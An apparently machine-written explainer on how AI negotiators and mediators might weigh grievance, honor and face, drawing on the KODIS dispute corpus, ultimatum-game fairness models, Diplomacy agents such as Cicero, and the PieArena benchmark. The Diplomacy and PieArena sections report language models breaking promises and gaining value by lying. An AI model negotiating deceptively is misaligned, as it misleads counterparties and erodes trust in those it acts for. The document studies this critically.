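# Should AI Negotiators and Mediators Weigh Grievance and Honor Alongside Material Stakes?

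## Disputes, grievances and the two roles an AI can take

In a negotiation, parties with different interests try to reach an agreement. Economists and computer scientists usually start their models of negotiation from the material stakes, meaning the money, goods, land or other tangible benefits each side would get from a settlement. People do not always behave as those models predict. They sometimes refuse settlements that would leave them better off because they feel cheated or insulted, and sometimes accept a smaller sum once the other side has apologized. AI systems now advise negotiators and help settle disputes, so their designers have to decide how such a system should treat a party who cares about more than the material stakes.

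### A quarrel over a basketball jersey

A buyer pays $75 on a sports website for a replica of a Kobe Bryant championship jersey as a present for a terminally ill nephew. The jersey that arrives is for a player the buyer has never heard of. The seller refuses a refund, saying that the listing offered a Los Angeles Lakers jersey but no particular player's, and that all sales are final. The buyer posts a review calling the seller a "liar and a crook", and the seller posts one calling the buyer a slanderer and a fraud. Both have near-spotless reputations to protect, and both may want an apology.

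Hale, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) had thousands of people act out this quarrel by text chat for *KODIS* (short for "KObe DISpute corpus"), a collection of texts for research. The scenario is useful because so little of it is about money. The refund is a material stake, and the reviews are partly one, since a bad reputation can lose a trader business, but an apology adds nothing material to the deal.

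The remaining element is grievance, a person's belief that another party wronged them and owes them something for it. Both sides have one here because the researchers gave them contradictory accounts. The buyer is told that the website clearly named Bryant and that the seller has since removed the name. The seller is told that the website clearly named nobody, and that an earlier seller had trouble with this customer, who may be trying to get a lower price. Both people can therefore argue in good faith while convinced that the other is lying.

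The reviews are also insulting. Honor is standing that a person must claim and defend. An unanswered insult reduces it, so a seller who cares about honor has to respond to the word "crook." Face is the respected image that a person tries to keep in front of others. A hostile public review damages face too, but retaliating may damage it further. Before the role-play, Hale and colleagues gave participants an 18-item questionnaire on how far their culture stresses honor, face or dignity (a sense of worth that does not depend on other people's opinion). One item reads, "People must always be ready to defend their honor."

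### How the researchers built the corpus

The researchers recruited 4,061 participants with ties to more than 75 countries between November 2023 and June 2024 through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. Each participant read one of the two roles and then divided 100 points among four issues: the refund, removal of the other side's review, keeping one's own review online, and a formal apology. In many laboratory negotiations, participants receive a table that fixes what each outcome is worth to them. Here they set the weights themselves, so a buyer who mostly wanted an apology could say so and earn money by getting one. Participants also gave reasons. One who wanted to keep a bad review online seemed more concerned about other customers than about the jersey, writing of the seller: "He's a crook and will defraud others".

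The pairs then took turns sending messages, and after eight messages either side could submit a final offer or walk away. When no human partner turned up within seven minutes, the language model GPT-4 played the other role, but the impasse rates below come from pairs of people.

Everyone earned $3.50 for taking part, plus a bonus of up to $3 in proportion to the points they won. If the talks ended without agreement, each side received a fixed $0.70. That sum illustrates a reservation point, the worst deal a party would accept. It is a little over 23% of $3, so a participant who cared only about the bonus should have taken any settlement worth 24 points or more. For a buyer who had put 50 points on the refund, getting half the money back was worth 25 points, which was better than walking out even if the seller never apologized. A buyer who felt insulted might still have held out for more.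 In that case the grievance had raised the reservation point, and an AI system that worked it out from the payoffs alone would have estimated it too low.

### How often the talks failed

*Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution* (Rakshit, Hale and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 2,025 of these disputes and found that 19% ended in impasse, compared with 3% in CaSiNo, an earlier corpus in which pairs of people bargained over camping supplies on a similar chat platform. (Hale and colleagues give slightly different rates, about 18% and 3.5%.) Nearly one in five KODIS pairs gave up the chance of a larger bonus, even though they were strangers role-playing a dispute over a jersey.

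After the chat, participants rated how much frustration they and their partner had expressed. Of the quarter of dialogues with the highest frustration ratings, 33% ended in impasse, compared with 6% of the quarter with the lowest.

Some of that gap may reflect reverse causation, since people who have just walked out of a negotiation are likely to remember it as frustrating. The order of events within the chats is better evidence. Hale and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to score the emotion in each message and found that buyers generally arrived angrier than sellers. In the talks that later failed, sellers responded with anger and the buyers grew angrier, while in the talks that succeeded, sellers held back and the buyers calmed down.

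Rakshit and colleagues reproduce a failed dialogue in which the material gap was only $25. The seller offered $50 for the returned jersey, proposed that both sides drop their reviews, and asked for an apology. The buyer agreed to drop the reviews but wanted the full $75 and refused to apologize, claiming to have done nothing wrong. Then the buyer mentioned a screenshot of the original listing, and the seller called the buyer a liar. The seller threatened to report the buyer for fraud, the buyer threatened to go to the Attorney General, and the seller walked away.

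Some participants surely walked out because the offer in front of them was worth less than 23 points, so this reading does not fit every impasse. The experiment also used only one scenario, and Hale and colleagues warn against applying its results directly to real conflicts. The participants were anonymous and had no shared past. A real buyer would have more money at stake, which should favor settlement, but would also care about a real nephew, which could make settlement harder. The experiment does not show which would matter more.

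### Why a dispute is not just a difficult deal

A dispute is a conflict in which one party makes a claim about a past wrong and the other rejects it. Deal-making is negotiation over a future exchange between parties who can usually go elsewhere. Someone who dislikes one car dealer's price can visit another dealer, but the jersey buyer can only get a refund from the shop that sold the jersey. According to Hale and colleagues, parties to a deal focus on possible future gains, while parties to a dispute look back at a relationship that has gone badly and have to manage the losses from ending it.

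In both deal-making and disputes, the parties may gain by trading issues that they value differently, which researchers call integrative potential. If the buyer cares only about the refund and the seller only about the review, each can have everything they want. But anger seems to have different effects in the two settings. Hale and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which angry negotiators won concessions in deal-making because the other side took the anger as a sign that they had reached their limit. In disputes, anger tends to provoke retaliation, and the parties move from discussing what they need to arguing about their rights, and then to threatening each other.

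This matters for AI because most computer science research on negotiation has studied deals. An AI negotiator that had learned from deal-making to gain concessions by showing anger could wreck the settlement of a dispute. Rakshit and colleagues tried emotion-labeling techniques that others had developed on deal-making dialogues, and the techniques did worse on disputes, which is modest evidence that methods do not carry over.

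The 16-point gap in impasse rates between KODIS and CaSiNo fits the theory, but the comparison does not show how much of the gap is due to the past wrong itself. The two corpora also differ in their stories, the issues negotiated and what the parties stood to earn, and KODIS was designed to provoke strong emotion.

### Acting for one side, or helping both

An AI system can enter the jersey dispute in one of two roles. A negotiator acts for one party, its principal. If the buyer is the principal, the AI's job is to get the buyer a good outcome, and the seller's feelings matter to that job mainly because they affect what the seller will agree to. The AI should keep the buyer's reservation point private, and it may present the buyer's side as strongly as honesty allows.

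A mediator is a neutral third party who helps the sides agree and cannot impose a settlement. Each side might tell an AI mediator in private that it would settle for less than it has demanded, and the mediator would have to handle both confidences fairly. It would also have to deal with both sides' grievances. If it soothes the buyer by agreeing that the seller behaved badly, it is no longer neutral.

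The two roles are easy to confuse. A shop's customer service chatbot may sound like a third party when it listens to a complaint and expresses regret, but it represents the shop. A buyer who mistakes it for a mediator may tell it things they would never tell the shop.

AI already has a place in both kinds of work, although the public evidence is thin and comes largely from organizations with something to sell or promote. Plentisoft's *Resolution.inc Announces Launch of AI-Powered Dispute Resolution Platform* (2026), a company announcement of December 4, describes a service where businesses, customers and AI agents settle disputes by mutual agreement and mediation. The American Arbitration Association (2026), which provides mediation as well as arbitration (where a neutral party decides the case), launched a program in September for leading arbitrators and mediators to examine the questions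 that AI raises. The association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026), a study run with the legal research company Jus Mundi, found that arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it more than those who do not, which may only mean that people who distrust AI avoid it. OKFN's *A Peace Negotiator’s Guide to AI* (2026), a newsletter of the Open Knowledge Foundation, advertised a September course on AI in conflict resolution to staff of the United Nations, the African Union and similar bodies. It also quoted a UN mediation adviser, Miloš Strugar, who said that such work needs "superior human intelligence". ПРАЙМ's *ИИ помогает готовиться к международным переговорам, заявил Дмитриев* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency Prime, covers remarks made on November 27 by Kirill Dmitriev, the Russian president's special envoy for investment and economic cooperation.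 Dmitriev said that AI helps people prepare for negotiations. They can ask it what a diplomatic agreement would look like and how to make the text reflect Russia's position more fully, he said, but they must always check the answers. Prime's report does not mention Ukraine, but 24 Канал's *Переговорщик Путина Дмитриев заявил, что консультируется с ИИ по поводу мирного соглашения* (2026), from a Ukrainian outlet, took the remarks to be about a peace agreement with Ukraine. It quoted Dmitriev as suggesting that one also ask how the agreement could address fears in Russia. In both accounts, AI helps a negotiator put one side's case.

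### Three ways to weigh a grievance

In either role, an AI system can treat a grievance as a forecast, a preference or a claim. Suppose the jersey buyer says that no refund will be enough without an apology.

An AI that weighs the grievance as a forecast uses it to predict behavior. If it acts for the seller, it would conclude that the buyer may well reject a refund that comes without an apology, and it might advise the seller to apologize. It would give the same advice whether or not the buyer deserved an apology, even if the buyer had made up the whole story. This kind of weighing is the hardest to object to, because even a negotiator whose only goal is to protect its principal's money loses that money if the other side walks out. The KODIS figures suggest that frustrated people often do.

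Weighing a grievance as a preference means treating the apology as one of the things the buyer wants, alongside the cash. In KODIS, for example, a buyer who gave the apology 30 points earned a 90-cent bonus for receiving it. An AI acting for that buyer could reasonably give up part of the refund to get the apology, just as it would for faster payment if the buyer cared about speed. It would still take no view on who was right, but it would need to know how much the buyer really wants the apology and whether they will still want it when they have calmed down.

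Weighing a grievance as a claim means asking whether the complaint is justified. Did the listing name Bryant, and did the seller change it afterwards? If so, the seller owes the buyer a refund and probably an apology, even if the buyer is too timid to ask. If not, the buyer's anger may be sincere, but the seller doesn't owe anything for it. Answering requires evidence about what happened and some standard of fair dealing. Nobody could do this from the KODIS chats, because the researchers wrote two incompatible stories and no true listing to check them against. Real disputes usually leave an order page or a screenshot, though often an incomplete one.

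The results can conflict. A seller's fury at being called a crook may be an excellent predictor of a walkout but have no merit if the seller did doctor the listing. An AI mediator that treated fury as evidence of merit would favor the angrier party, and parties would soon learn that anger helps them. One that looked only at merit might propose a just settlement that the seller immediately rejects. Weighing claims is also more awkward for a mediator than for a negotiator. A negotiator can tell its principal in private that the complaint is weak and go on representing them, but a mediator that says this to one side has begun to act as a judge, and that side may well stop talking to it.

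## Unfair offers, and AI agents that must predict refusal

An AI system that considers grievances in order to predict what people will do has to predict when they will turn down money. Economists study such refusals with the ultimatum game, which reduces a negotiation to one offer and one reply. A proposer receives a sum, say $10, and offers part of it to a responder. If the responder accepts, each keeps their share; otherwise both get nothing. The players are normally strangers who meet once, so refusing cannot win a better offer later.

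If both players cared only about money, the proposer would offer a cent and the responder would take it. People rarely play that way. Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze described the first experiment in *An Experimental Analysis of Ultimatum Bargaining* (1982), and researchers have since repeated it in many countries. Hessel Oosterbeek, Randolph Sloof and Gijs van de Kuilen pooled the results in *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (2004). On average, proposers offered 40% of the sum and responders refused 16% of offers. Responders almost always accept half the sum but refuse offers below a fifth of it about half the time.

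Refusals become rarer as the sum grows. Steffen Andersen and colleagues ran the ultimatum game in northeast India for sums as large as several months' wages, and at that level refusals nearly disappeared (*Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, 2011). So an AI negotiator should expect more refusals on principle over a $75 jersey than over a house.

### A formula for refusal

Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), explained these refusals by supposing that people dislike unequal outcomes. In their model, a person who receives x while the other player receives y values the result at

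U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

The weight α (alpha) measures envy, the discomfort of getting less than the other player, and β (beta) measures guilt, the discomfort of getting more. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that guilt is never stronger than envy.

Suppose the pie is $10 and the responder has an envy weight of 1. An offer of $3 leaves the proposer with $7, which is $4 more, so the responder values the deal at 3 − 4 = −1. Refusing leaves both with nothing and is worth 0, so the responder refuses. An offer of $4 leaves a gap of only $2 and is worth 4 − 2 = 2, so the responder accepts. Any offer s below half is worth s − (10 − 2s), or 3s − 10, which is negative when s is less than about $3.33. In this example, envy raises the responder's reservation point from zero to that amount.

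For other values of the envy weight α, the lowest acceptable offer is 10α / (1 + 2α) dollars, which is $2.50 when α is 0.5 and $4.44 when α is 4. It is always below $5, so nobody in the model refuses an even split.

A negotiator usually has to guess a stranger's envy weight from what people in general are like. Fehr and Schmidt estimated from earlier experiments that about 30% of people have an envy weight of 0, 30% a weight of 0.5, 30% a weight of 1, and 10% a weight of 4. These rough figures are enough to work out what a completely selfish proposer should offer, assuming responders accept when indifferent.

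| Offer from $10 | Responders who accept | Proposer keeps, if accepted | Proposer's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing | 30% | $10.00 | $3.00 |
| $2.50 | 60% | $7.50 | $4.50 |
| $3.33 | 90% | $6.67 | $6.00 |
| $4.44 | 100% | $5.56 | $5.56 |

A proposer who cares only about money does best by offering $3.33. On average, this earns the proposer twice as much as a token offer. One responder in ten will refuse it, but it still earns more than the $4.44 that everyone would accept, because winning over the most envious responders costs more than it brings in.

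### Why intentions matter

Fehr and Schmidt's formula contains only the two shares, so a responder should react to an 8/2 split the same way however it came about. Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher tested this in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (2003). Proposers chose between two fixed splits of 10 points. One always gave the proposer 8 and the responder 2, and the other varied. Of the responders, 44% refused the 8/2 split when the alternative was 5/5, and 9% refused it when the alternative was 10/0.

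Matthew Rabin had already proposed a model that could explain such a difference, in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics* (1993). In Rabin's model, people want to be kind to those who are kind to them and to hurt those who are unkind. A player's total satisfaction is

money + K · (1 + k)

where K is how kind the player believes the other side is being, and k is how kind the player is in return. If K is negative, the player gains satisfaction by making k negative too, which in the ultimatum game means refusing.

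Rabin judges a player's kindness by what else they could have done. The benchmark is the midpoint between the best and worst payoffs the player could have given the other without wasting anything. Giving more than the midpoint is kind, and giving less is unkind. Dividing the difference from the midpoint by the range of possible payoffs puts kindness on a common scale. Suppose the proposer expects the responder to accept. If the proposer could give either 2 or 5 points, the midpoint is 3.5, so giving 2 is unkind and scores (2 − 3.5) / 3 = −0.5. If the proposer could give either 2 or 0, the midpoint is 1, so giving 2 is kind and scores (2 − 1) / 2 = +0.5.

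| The proposer's other option | Responders who refused 8/2 | Kindness of 8/2 by Rabin's measure |
|---|---|---|
| 5/5 | 44% | −0.5 |
| 2/8 | 27% | −0.5 |
| None (8/2 was the only choice) | 18% | 0 |
| 10/0 | 9% | +0.5 |

Rabin's measure gets the overall order roughly right, but it doesn't explain why responders were more forgiving of a proposer whose only alternative was to take the small share, perhaps because few people would expect such a sacrifice. The measure also doesn't account for the 18% who refused even when the proposer had no choice, which shows that some people object to inequality itself. Rabin's model does better than Fehr and Schmidt's on large sums because it gives kindness a fixed maximum and minimum, so enough money will always outweigh it. Fehr and Schmidt's formula sets the same percentage cutoff whether the sum is $10 or $10 million.

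Grievance is more closely tied to intentions than to inequality, because it requires someone to blame. A responder who gets 2 points from a proposer who had no other option is worse off than the proposer but has no reason to feel wronged. Likewise, in the jersey dispute, a buyer who thinks the seller made an honest mistake loses as much money as one who thinks the seller changed the listing afterwards, but only the second thinks the seller cheated.

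To predict refusals, an AI negotiator should therefore estimate what the other side thinks the AI's principal could have offered. If a seller can refund only $50 because of a rule the seller did not write, explaining the rule may save the deal without a larger refund. The explanation has to be true, because a buyer who discovers that the seller made it up will have a stronger grievance.

### When the offer comes from a machine

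If people refuse unfair offers because of the intention behind them, they should accept such offers more often from a machine that has no intentions. Alan Sanfey and colleagues found early evidence of this in *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game* (2003). They scanned the brains of 19 people responding to proposed splits of $10. Participants refused offers of $1 and $2 more often when they believed the offers came from a person rather than a computer. The low offers from people also produced more activity in the anterior insula, a brain region associated with disgust and other unpleasant feelings.

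Participants in 2003 may have tolerated the computer's unfair offers because it could not mean to cheat them, or because it lost nothing when they refused. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) reviews later experiments, which have given mixed results. In one repeated ultimatum game, people refused disadvantageous offers from AI more often than comparable offers from humans. In a one-shot version, people treated human and algorithmic opponents much alike overall, but gave up more of their own money when the algorithm's earnings went to a person.

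Fu and colleagues ran their own experiment at the University of Osaka in March 2026, with 78 participants and a game closer to real haggling. Two players divided 100 points. The first player made an offer, which the second could accept or answer with a counteroffer. The first could then accept the counteroffer or make a final offer, and if the second refused that, both got nothing. Each refusal reduced the value of the first player's points by 40% and the second player's by 60%. Participants played ten games in changing roles, and the researchers paid them for one of those games, chosen at random.

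Working backwards shows what purely selfish players would do. In the final stage, the first player could keep essentially all 100 points. In the middle stage, the second player would therefore have to offer 60 to win acceptance, and could keep 40. Because of the delay, those 40 points would be worth only 16 at the start, so the first player should open with an offer of 16. Almost nobody did. Opening offers between humans averaged 41.7 points, and people were somewhat less generous to the AI, the language model GPT-5.4, offering it 38.2 on average. Even splits were three times as common between humans, who made 27 such offers out of 130 to each other and 9 to the AI.

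Human responders accepted unfair offers, meaning those below 50 points, about equally often from a person (85.3%) and from the AI (86.0%). The AI nearly always offered exactly 40. Refusing that could not earn a responder more money, since keeping all 100 points in the next stage would also have been worth only 40. Some people still refused, although participants reported less anger and disappointment after playing against the AI than after playing against a person. The difference that Sanfey and colleagues found did begin to appear in the last five rounds, when responders were significantly less likely to accept unfair offers from people than from the AI.

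In a third group, the AI's earnings could go to a person. Each participant had a 50% chance of being paid according to what an AI agent had earned against somebody else, instead of their own earnings. In this group, people accepted 97.6% of the AI's unfair offers. They refused only three opening offers, compared with 18 in the group where the AI's points were worth nothing to anyone. Fu and colleagues suggest that refusing could now hurt another person as well as punish an unfair offer. But people did not become significantly more generous when they made the opening offer.

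The three refusals and the 18 come from a handful of participants, because each group had only 26 people, who made several decisions each. The payment rule also changed more than who benefited, because participants' own bargaining now determined their pay only half the time. And participants had to work out from the rule for their own pay that the AI's points might go to someone else, because the researchers never told them directly.

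Still, the result matters for AI negotiators, which nearly always act for somebody. It suggests that people may be more willing to settle if they know the AI is acting for a person. But the beneficiaries in the experiment were fellow participants who had done nothing wrong, while in a dispute the beneficiary is the person the other side blames. A jersey buyer who thinks the seller is a crook may enjoy refusing an offer because the refusal will cost the seller money.

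### Aggressive bargaining that paid

The argument for weighing fairness as a way to predict refusal is that unfair offers lead to refusals that hurt the proposer. In an experiment reported in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the most aggressive bargainers earned the most even though many of their proposals were refused, which seems at first to contradict this argument.

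Qian and colleagues recruited 216 people in the United States to trade colored chips in groups of three. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, and each player had a private value for every other color, drawn at random between 10 cents and $1. Players could gain by trading chips they valued less for chips they valued more, and each made three proposals per game. The researchers paid each person whatever they gained in one of their two games. They then gave the same starting positions to groups of language models (GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024) and to groups of Bayesian agents, which were programs written for this game.

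A Bayesian agent starts by treating every combination of values for the other players as possible. For each trade it could propose, it multiplies its own gain by the probability that someone will accept, then proposes the trade with the highest result. Whenever a player accepts or refuses a trade, the agent rules out the values that do not fit that choice. When another player proposes a trade, the agent accepts if it gains anything.

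The Bayesian groups captured between 74% and 80% of the largest total gain possible. In the version with three colors, people captured 59% and the best language models 62%. People tended to offer one chip for one chip, which looks fair. The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they gave. GPT-4o often offered several chips for one, which other copies of GPT-4o readily accepted.

Concern for fairness may cause part of the human shortfall. Suppose that one player values blue chips at 60 cents, another values them at 90 cents, and both value green chips at 50 cents. The first player would lose 10 cents by swapping one blue chip for one green chip, but each player would gain 30 cents if the first traded two blue chips for three green ones. A rule of one chip for one chip prevents this trade, even though it benefits both players equally.

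But the experiment doesn't show that people would accept the Bayesian agents' demands. Qian and colleagues never mixed the groups, so the agents bargained only with copies of themselves, which had no sense of fairness. The agents refused a trade only when it would have lost them money. Refusing also had milder consequences than in the ultimatum game, where it leaves both players with nothing. Here, everyone kept their chips and the turn passed to the next player. Qian and colleagues see no reason to expect the agents' behavior to work in real negotiations, especially repeated ones that depend on trust.

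The experiment does refute the stronger claim that ignoring fairness always costs money. Whether it does depends on who the other side is and what is lost if they refuse. A company whose AI sends thousands of low offers to strangers may lose little when some walk away, but a divorcing parent who will deal with the same person for the next ten years could lose a great deal. A high refusal rate doesn't prove bad bargaining either, since the selfish proposer in the earlier table also did best with offers that were sometimes refused.

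### Diplomacy and the limits of self-play

The board game Diplomacy gave AI researchers a harder test, because no player starts out strong enough to win alone, and players can betray their allies. Seven players, each representing a European power before the First World War, compete for 34 supply centers. They negotiate in private to persuade others to help them, then all reveal their moves at once, and no promise is binding. In a version called no-press Diplomacy, players cannot send messages, so they have to judge each other by their moves.

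Programs had already mastered chess, Go and poker by self-play, in which an algorithm improves by playing against copies of itself. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play can in principle produce a strategy that no opponent will beat on average. That guarantee doesn't hold in games that reward cooperation, because what works then depends on what other players expect. For example, a program trained with copies of itself could learn to drive on the left, which would be dangerous on an American road because everyone else drives on the right.

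DORA, an agent that learned Diplomacy entirely by self-play, had this problem. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) reports that it was superhuman in a two-player version of the game. In the full game, one DORA agent did no better than average against six agents built on records of human play. When one of those agents played against six DORA agents, it lost badly. Each kind had learned its own conventions and did poorly among players who followed different ones.

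The same thing could easily happen in the ultimatum game. If two programs play each other and learn only from their earnings, the responder will tend to learn to accept any positive offer, and the proposer to offer as little as possible. These strategies work well against each other, but a proposer trained this way would earn far less against people than it did in training.

Researchers responded by building agents around records of how people play. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) describes an early agent that imitated human players and improved on that imitation by searching for better moves. It ranked in the top 2% of human players on a popular Diplomacy website. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes Diplodocus, an agent trained through self-play but steered towards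 human behavior. It played well with people in a 200-game tournament that included experts.

### How Cicero stayed close to human behavior

Later in 2022 Meta presented Cicero, which could also negotiate in English. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, reports that they trained it on records of 125,261 online games, about 40,000 of which included messages. One part of the system predicted what the other players would do and chose a plan. A language model then wrote messages to fit the plan.

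To keep self-play from drifting into strategies that would baffle people, Bakhtin and colleagues penalized departures from human behavior. In simplified form, each player in the model tries to maximize

expected success in the game − λ · (distance from human play)

The distance is a standard statistical measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Here it measures how far a player's mix of moves departs from what an imitation of human players would choose. The number λ (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty. The model predicts that players will act much as people usually do when λ is large, and that they will do whatever works best when it is small.

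Suppose that people in a certain position keep a promise 90% of the time, and that keeping it is worth 0.5 to the player while breaking it is worth 0.6. A player without the penalty would always break the promise. With λ at 1, the formula gives a betrayal rate of about 11%, close to the human rate of 10%. The rate rises to about 23% with λ at 0.1 and to more than 99% with λ at 0.01.

The human records made Cicero's forecasts sensitive to resentment, though nobody had programmed a rule for it. Bakhtin and colleagues give an example in which Cicero, playing France, proposed to end a long fight with England. If England agreed, Cicero predicted an 85% chance that England would withdraw, and pulled back its own fleet. If England instead replied, "You've been fighting me all game," and said it could not trust France, Cicero predicted about a 90% chance that England would attack, and attacked first.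 Cicero used the grievance only to predict England's next move, and did not consider whether the complaint was fair or whether an apology might help.

Bakhtin and colleagues also acknowledge that Cicero considered messages only in terms of the current turn's moves and did not model how they might affect a relationship over the rest of the game. When choosing its own final move, Cicero used a very small λ of 0.003, which let it depart further from human habits than it predicted other players would.

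Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people, who did not know they were facing an AI. Its average score was 25.8%, more than double its opponents' 12.4%, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

### What people did when they knew

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) examined whether Cicero had won by negotiating well or just by moving its pieces well. They ran 24 new games in which the human players knew that at least one opponent was a machine. Before each round of messages, players recorded the moves they intended to make. If a player then switched to a move someone had suggested, the researchers counted it as successful persuasion. Players also marked which of their own messages were lies.

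Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It filled 99 of the 168 seats, which alone would have produced only about 14 wins. Its messages contributed much less. Cicero's attempts to persuade people succeeded 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% for people persuading each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues describe its communication as transactional. It proposed moves that suited its strategy and did little of the alliance-building the best human players are known for.

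People also lied to Cicero more often than to each other. They marked as lies 273 of roughly 5,150 messages to Cicero, or 5.3%, and 45 of roughly 2,280 messages to other people, or 2.0%. (Wongkamjan and colleagues divide both counts by all the messages that people sent, which gives 3.7% and 0.6% and makes the relative gap look wider.) Wongkamjan and colleagues link the difference to a belief among players that Cicero does not hold grudges. If they are right, a willingness to take offense has some strategic value, because players may hesitate to cheat someone who will remember it for the rest of the game but have no such reason to hesitate with an AI negotiator that forgives everything.

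Players did not trust Cicero much, despite its honesty. They suspected 14.4% of its messages of being lies, twice the rate for messages from other people. Yet an automated check found that Cicero broke its commitments to people less often than people broke theirs to one another. About half of the broken promises the check flagged were false alarms, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Language models at the same board

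By 2025, general-purpose language models could play Diplomacy without special training. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, had many of them play against other models, with no people involved. They used GPT-4o to identify promises in the messages of four models and to check whether the next moves kept them. The models broke between 35% and 51% of their promises. They usually kept promises to stay out of a fight, which cost little, and broke most promises to support another player's units. (These rates are not comparable with Cicero's, which Wongkamjan and colleagues calculated as a share of all messages.)

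Duffy and colleagues also set up a position in which every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey which method to use to win them over. Lying and sincere apology both worked much better than appealing to reason, empathy or fairness. All the other powers were copies of one small model, Mistral-Small, so the result may reflect a quirk of that model and does not show how people would respond.

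*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) offers better evidence for human players. It used a language model to label the tactics in messages from thousands of human games and compared them with how many supply centers each player gained that year. Discussing specific moves had the strongest correlation with success (0.24), followed by building rapport (0.20). The correlation for apologizing for past moves was 0.18. These correlations are weak, and players who are already doing well may write more and friendlier messages. Still, the results count against the idea that such talk is a waste of time in a competitive game.

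Li and colleagues then asked three small language models to write the next message in 1,000 of these conversations. All three gave less reassurance and shared fewer personal thoughts than people did. Further training on messages from successful human players brought the models closer to human style overall, but those two gaps persisted. The study tested only single replies, so it doesn't show whether a more human style would win more games. The models in both 2025 studies are also well behind today's best, which may not have the same weaknesses. But the Diplomacy research still shows that an agent that has learned only from copies of itself may be badly wrong about people.

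### What a score in dollars leaves out

Newer tests of AI negotiators use business cases. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) adapts exercises from business-school negotiation courses, such as haggling over the price of a property or settling the terms of a job offer. Each side has a private sheet that gives its payoff for every possible agreement and for walking away. A side's surplus is how much more it gets from the agreement than from walking away. The two surpluses together make up the pie, and the leaderboard ranks models by the share of the pie they take. If an agreement leaves one side $6,000 better off than walking away and the other $4,000 better off, their shares are 60% and 40%.

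By that measure, AI negotiators are already good. GPT-5, a 2025 model, took an average of 60.3% of the pie when it bargained over a property price with students who had just finished a negotiation course. In the job-offer case, which had several issues to trade, students with extra coaching took 53.8%, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

The scores have little to do with grievance, because the parties are making deals and have no past wrong to argue about. The payoff sheet also fixes what everyone should want, whereas participants in the jersey experiment set their own weights. In PieArena, an apology doesn't raise a negotiator's score unless it changes the terms of the contract. A negotiator who gave up $500 to let the other side leave with dignity would rank lower.

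Zhu and colleagues measured some of what the leaderboard omits. They used language models to estimate how often each negotiator lied and what reputation its conduct would earn, and they checked those ratings against human ones. When models negotiated against each other, those that lied more than their opponents got a larger share of the value being divided, and those with better reputations got a smaller share. Both effects were just under two percentage points for a typical difference between negotiators.

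A developer who trained an agent only to rank higher on such a leaderboard might therefore be rewarding it for lying. The agent would face no consequences for lying in a single exercise, but a real counterpart might refuse to deal with the agent's principal again, warn others, or agree to the terms and then carry them out grudgingly. Measuring those consequences would require the same people to meet more than once and be free to walk away from someone who had treated them badly the first time.

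## Honor and face: why insults end negotiations

The payoff sheets that researchers use to score AI negotiators don't count insults, because an insult takes no money from anyone. But an insult can still end a negotiation, and may have done so in the jersey dialogue that failed over a $25 gap. Someone who feels insulted may see accepting the next offer as accepting the insult too.

### How people respond to insults

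The sociologist Erving Goffman explained in *On Face-Work* (1955) why people take such care over small slights. In any encounter people present themselves as a certain kind of person, such as an honest trader, and they have face as long as others accept this. Since others can stop at any moment, people usually protect each other's face as well as their own. They overlook mistakes and refuse requests politely. To repair an offense, someone normally points it out, the offender apologizes or explains, the offended person accepts, and the offender thanks them. If the offender won't apologize or explain, the offended person has to either drop the matter and lose face, or press it and risk a fight.

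How much an insult hurts also depends on where people think a person's worth comes from. Angela Leung and Dov Cohen, in *Within- and Between-Culture Variation* (2011), distinguished three kinds of culture. In a dignity culture, everyone is born with equal worth that nobody can take away, so people can ignore an insult. In honor and face cultures, worth depends on other people. People in an honor culture can gain or lose standing in competition with others, so they have to answer an insult. In a face culture, standing comes mostly from a person's place in a stable hierarchy, so people value humility and harmony and avoid retaliating.

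Researchers usually associate dignity with Western countries, honor with the Middle East and Latin America, and face with East Asia. Hale and colleagues expect people in dignity cultures to respond to an insult with a shrug or even a smile, people in honor cultures with intense anger, and people in face cultures with no visible emotion. This lack of visible emotion could easily mislead an AI mediator that looks for angry words, because a party who has gone quiet may already have decided not to settle.

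*Insult, Aggression, and the Southern Culture of Honor* (1996) describes the best-known experiment on honor. Dov Cohen, Richard Nisbett and colleagues had an accomplice bump into male students at the University of Michigan and call them an "asshole." Of the students from the northern United States, 65% seemed more amused than angry, while 85% of southerners seemed more angry than amused. In another version, a large man walked towards the student down a narrow corridor. Southerners who had not been insulted stepped aside when he was about nine feet away, but those who had been insulted waited until he was about three feet away.

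In *Cultural Variance in the Interpersonal Effects of Anger in Negotiations* (2010), Hajo Adam, Aiwa Shirako and William Maddux found that European Americans conceded more to an angry counterpart than to a calm one, while Asians and Asian Americans conceded less. But when the researchers told participants whether showing anger was acceptable, the two groups reacted similarly. The original difference may therefore have come from different ideas about when anger is acceptable, which an AI could ask about or set out at the start.

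### What the questionnaire measures

People in KODIS fill out an 18-item questionnaire. With their culture in mind, they rate statements such as "People should be very humble to maintain good relationships" on a seven-point scale. Each person gets separate scores for dignity, face and honor. These scores are almost unrelated. The correlation between face and honor was only 0.07, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so plenty of people score high on both or low on both.

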